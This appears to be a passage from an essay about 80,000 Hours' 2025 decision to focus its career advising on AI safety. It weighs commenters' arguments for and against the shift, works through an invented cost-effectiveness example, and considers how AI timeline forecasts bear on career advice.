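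In November 2026, the main menu of the 80,000 Hours website still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems, with a link explaining why to focus on AI above them. This fits the promise to keep old material available, but is little evidence of whom the advisers accept. The organisation's list of its posts shows no new strategy after May. As of September, the latest six-monthly update on its *Organisational reviews* page covered the end of 2025, so 80,000 Hours had yet to report how many people it advised in 2026.

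80,000 Hours has widened its audience within AI more than its range of causes. On 25 November, Rob Wiblin, a longtime podcast host at 80,000 Hours, offered seven projects for people who can't switch to working on AI risk full time (*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 2026). He argued that the general public could together have an even larger effect than the AI companies, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about.

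## Should advising concentrate on AI safety? The arguments tested

Most of the arguments for and against concentrating career advice on AI appeared in March 2025, in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement. Several critics worked on AI or thought the new direction was valuable. They disagreed with 80,000 Hours about what a career advising organization should do if it believes AI matters most.

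### Acting on a best guess

Zach Groff works on AI full time and thought that AI risk was probably the most pressing issue, but still argued that central organisations in effective altruism shouldn't "go all-in on a single cause", because nobody can be confident enough about which cause comes first. Ranking existential risk first seems to require longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. It may also require what philosophers call fanaticism, which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a much more certain smaller one. Groff wanted to give some weight to causes that need neither assumption, and to consider rules of thumb as well as expected value. Groff added that AGI timelines had shortened, but that this didn't make AGI obviously more dangerous than people had thought.

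Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanaticism, though doing so might require some concern for future beings. Groff found this reasonable but still thought the worry serious enough that an organisation that had started out general shouldn't give AGI overwhelming priority. Michael Dickens argued that people can care about extinction without being longtermists, but that ranking it first probably does take longtermism or something like it, because work on factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term. Greg Colbourn doubted that the best global health charities were also more cost-effective than work on extinction, and guessed that campaigning for a pause in AI development might buy a year of healthy life for about a dollar. That estimate divides a few billion dollars for each year of delay among everyone alive. It works only if extinction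 would otherwise follow and the money would buy the delay.

Chana Messinger, who had recently moved from the Centre for Effective Altruism to 80,000 Hours, defended the decision differently. Messinger wanted organisations to act on their beliefs, while giving due weight to rules of thumb, and not miss the biggest thing happening in the world. Messinger also said the decision could turn out to be wrong if 80,000 Hours lost part of its audience, misjudged the size of the risk, or damaged the community that supplies its future recruits.

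Groff's reasons apply more to a movement than to any one organisation. A movement can stay diverse while some of its organisations specialise, and Koehler hoped it would. But 80,000 Hours is the largest adviser, so its choice of cause strongly affects how diverse the movement's advice is.

Other critics doubted that sending more people into AI would help at all. Geoffrey Miller saw no credible path to safe AGI, and thought 80,000 Hours had done harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies in the hope of improving them from within. Koehler replied that she and others at 80,000 Hours were much less pessimistic, and that working out how to make a long pause possible would fall within the new focus. If Miller is even partly right, concentrating on AI is riskier than it looks, because an adviser that did so would have no work on other problems to fall back on, as a cross-cause adviser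 would.

### Who would stay away

Groff also cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have got involved if it hadn't focused on their top cause. For most of them, that cause wasn't existential risk. This is a reason to expect an AI-focused adviser to lose some clients, though not necessarily 30%. The question was about joining a movement rather than booking a call, and the 30% presumably includes some people whose top cause is AI.

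Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, gave an example of how a narrower site could turn away people who would later support AI safety. Barbe found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good through work, and would have skipped a site about AI or existential risk. Barbe later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and the largest share of Barbe's donations the previous year went to AI.

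Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but she hoped to attract new people, such as older professionals and those motivated by urgency. She also thought that telling readers how pressing AI seemed could still do more good overall, because careers differ so much in impact. The popularity of 80,000 Hours' videos since then suggests that AI can attract a large audience, but it doesn't show how many viewers will change careers.

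University groups had a more immediate problem, because they would now need another adviser for new members who hadn't chosen a cause. The University of Chicago group had always asked students to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours at the end of its introductory course. Noah Birnbaum expected the group to stop doing this and didn't yet know where to send students instead. henryj, a former organiser there, said the calls mattered even though few students got one, because the prospect of personal advice was "a powerful carrot" and the exercises that came with it were useful in themselves.

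In the comments, Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours proposed giving students a list of advisers to choose from. Michael St Jules would send people interested in AI to 80,000 Hours, those interested in animals to Animal Advocacy Careers, and everyone else to Probably Good. An organiser, akash, already required two one-on-one conversations with mentors as part of the group's course, using a worksheet copied from 80,000 Hours. These are workable replacements for the call itself, but a student mentor can't offer an experienced adviser's knowledge or contacts.

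### Honesty with clients

Nick Laing thought it had made sense to send students to 80,000 Hours while it at least seemed open to a range of causes, but said that doing so now felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that the change was a substantial improvement. He argued that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was better to be open about them and let people decide.

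A commenter called Jason thought Nanda had overlooked an earlier question, which was how far an organisation should influence its clients. Career advice can range from counselling, where the adviser helps clients pursue their own aims, to recruiting for a cause. An organisation first has to decide how much influence to exert, and honesty then requires it to tell clients. Jason pointed out that therapists commonly keep their opinions in the background without being dishonest, and thought an adviser could likewise believe in one cause and remain open to others during a call. However, Jason didn't want 80,000 Hours to become a pure counselling service, since its purpose had never been to benefit the client.

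Jason is right that honesty alone can't justify the focus on AI, since honesty would equally require a cross-cause adviser to be clear about its own approach. But the comparison with therapy has limits. Therapy is for the client's benefit, whereas people come to these advisers wanting to help others and may well want to know if the adviser thinks one option would help far more people than another. A cross-cause adviser can tell them and still help them with the option they prefer.

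Ben Plaut, another AI safety researcher, asked 80,000 Hours whether it now wanted to help people do the most good by their own definition or by its own. Plaut thought the second approach could be right in this case but had a downside for the community, which had treated effective altruism as a question rather than a settled answer. A commenter called calebp saw a practical advantage in the second approach, because an organisation whose public mission matches its staff's beliefs can more easily hire people who know a lot about AI.

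### Who should do which job

In the most upvoted comment in the thread, Rockwell was excited about the new direction but wanted the old 80,000 Hours to exist as well. The organisation had spent thirteen years refining its advice, building trust and rising in search rankings, and Rockwell thought smaller projects couldn't replace that in the short term. Rockwell suggested launching the AI work under a separate name, and argued that even if AGI was five years away, the world would still need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work, whether or not they believed the forecast.

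Cody Fenwick agreed about the specialists but said that 80,000 Hours had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and that the site didn't convey how urgent AI seemed. Another commenter, Simon Newstead, noted that a new brand would take years to build, a serious drawback if only a few years may be left.

Jakob Lohmar put the case against the change as a short argument:

1. At least one organisation in effective altruism should give career advice across causes.
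2. If there should be such an organisation, it should be 80,000 Hours.
3. So 80,000 Hours should give career advice across causes.

Jason used the same form of argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that 80,000 Hours should focus on AI. Jason argued that at least one organisation should soon give excellent advice on careers in AI risk, and that 80,000 Hours could do so faster than anyone else. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to ask which gap in advice would do more harm over the next one to three years, and which gap another organisation could fill more easily. Lohmar replied that 80,000 Hours' history and brand suited it particularly well to the cross-cause role.

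By late 2026, Successif had partly filled the gap in AI safety, and Probably Good had partly filled the gap across causes. But Probably Good hasn't matched the reach of 80,000 Hours' website and job board, so Rockwell's worry looks more justified for the website and job board than for calls.

Another commenter suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism take over the cross-cause services. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wanted the services to exist but said the Centre had neither the staff nor the infrastructure for career advice. He thought Probably Good seemed "a natural home for many of these activities", but he did not offer it money or staff.

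### Teaching methods as well as a cause

An adviser can focus on AI and still teach people how to compare causes. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025), writing in a personal capacity, argued that 80,000 Hours' web team should do both. Her first reason was that it is hard to tell which efforts to improve the future of AI are beneficial, so people need to be able to change course. Her second was that advanced AI will raise moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as what rights AI systems should have, in a field full of money and hype. She considered the objection that the field now has established plans and needs people to carry them out, but thought the field was still largely "feeling around in the dark".

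Eli Rose, who funds both AI safety and effective altruism groups, agreed, and thought people from effective altruism were still better, person for person, at founding useful AI safety research agendas. Holly Elmore objected that the movement's AI safety work had become "a talent program for Anthropic" and that growing it wouldn't teach flexible thinking. In Ben West's experience, by contrast, people from effective altruism made up more than 80% of those on the least glamorous AI safety projects West had worked on, but usually seemed to be under a quarter of trust and safety teams at AI companies. These are insiders' impressions, but they matter for advising because the value of a move into AI depends on which job the person takes.

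In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, wanted the movement to take on a wider set of AI-related problems while continuing its work on global health, animals, AI safety and pandemics. The new problems included the welfare and character of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, and the risk of people using AI to seize power. He worried that "principles-first" could become an excuse for keeping the same causes. But he warned that the newer areas had few organisations and fellowships, so most people interested in them would have to work elsewhere for now and be ready to switch. Advisers would find it difficult to give that advice in a single call.

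Laing replied that people who had built up skills and contacts in one area shouldn't hurry to the next. MacAskill answered that the movement aims to do the most good, and that priorities set before such rapid change are unlikely to stay right throughout it.

In a 2026 essay, Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, urged effective altruists to rebuild local communities where people work out their own view of the world. He thought the most impressive people in the movement "believe in the tools more than the conclusions". One commenter replied that a movement couldn't both do this and treat the case for AI safety as settled. The commenter also said that people with careers in other causes were getting less out of the movement, and that funding for their projects had dried up. Another disagreed about the funding and counted 148 roles that Probably Good's job board had published in the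 previous four days, only ten of them explicitly in AI safety.

### An invented example

A small example with invented figures shows how much the choice depends on the value of different career changes. Suppose that for every 100 calls, an AI-focused service moves 6 people into AI safety. A cross-cause service moves 3 people into AI safety and 5 into other causes. Let a move into AI safety be worth 1 and a move into another cause be worth *v*. With equal numbers of calls, the cross-cause service does more good if

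3 + 5*v* > 6, so *v* > 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

A move into another cause therefore has to be worth more than 60% of a move into AI safety. That threshold depends on the number of calls and on how many people would have made the same move anyway.

| Assumption | Focused service | Cross-cause service | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal calls, every move counts | 6 | 3 + 5*v* | 60% |
| Focused service holds 30% fewer calls | 4.2 | 3 + 5*v* | 24% |
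| Half the AI moves and a fifth of the others would have happened anyway | 3 | 1.5 + 4*v* | 37.5% |
| A fifth of the AI moves and half of the others would have happened anyway | 4.8 | 2.4 + 2.5*v* | 96% |

80,000 Hours could lose part of its audience without holding fewer advising calls. If 30% of its applicants had stayed away in 2024, it would still have had about five for each call, though fewer good candidates to choose from. A smaller service with unfilled call slots would lose more, because it would also hold fewer calls.

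Many people might move into AI safety without advice. MacAskill described a strong supply of recruits from research fellowships and said that some employers start safety researchers at around $1 million a year, including equity. Someone replying to Reardon called the field "hypercompetitive" and said that one more applicant would add little value. But advice could still have a large effect by directing people to roles that employers struggle to fill. No published figures show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

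The choice also depends on how an adviser handles uncertainty about *v*, so uncertainty about causes doesn't automatically favour spreading advice across them. Suppose the adviser thinks *v* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.5. The average is 0.8, which favours the cross-cause service. If the adviser instead sets the value of a move into another cause at 1, a move into AI safety is worth either 10 or about 0.67. The average is then about 5.3, and the focused service wins by 32 to 21. The second method gives much more weight to the possibility that AI work is ten times as valuable, which is a mild version of what troubled Groff.

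### Short timelines and slow careers

When 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible, David Mathers objected that one of the forecasts it cited didn't really measure AGI, because an AI could meet the criteria without ever working on one task for days. Bowerman agreed that it was a "mediocre proxy".

The evidence for short timelines has since become much stronger, though not steadily. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But the group soon expected AI to automate coding earlier than it had previously forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5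 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

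They changed their forecast mainly because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), adds that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation. Its main estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

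This supports 80,000 Hours' claim that AI is urgent, but it is less helpful for deciding what to tell a particular client, since many careers take years of preparation. MacAskill considered a typical university group member, aged 20, who needs three years before contributing to AI safety. A student recruited in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at best. One who gets the same advice in December 2026 would start at the end of 2029, at least two years after the date the November forecast gives for a superhuman researcher.

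Experienced people can often move faster. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, an interview with Qureshi (2026), the 80,000 Hours co-founder said that people could get into operations, communications or policy work on AI within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. Todd recommended a short course, conversations with possible employers and a project to show them. He set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone should plan around the shortest timeline. A senior official may have the most influence now, while a new graduate may have more to offer later.

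In the invented example, suppose a third of the moves into AI safety come too late to help, and no other moves do. The focused service's total falls to 4 and the cross-cause service's to 2 + 5*v*, so the threshold drops from 60% to 40%. Long training for other causes could also lose value if AI transforms those fields in the meantime, but someone who starts work at an effective malaria charity next month avoids most of this problem.

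MacAskill doubted that people should plan mainly for very short timelines, because events would then be chaotic and hard to steer, whereas longer timelines would give the movement time to grow and learn. For students in particular, he favoured problems that will still matter after researchers have either worked out how to control AI or failed to. The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety student groups can take advantage of the current boom in interest. His best guess was that universities should have both AI safety and effective altruism groups where possible, with shared events on preparing for AGI.
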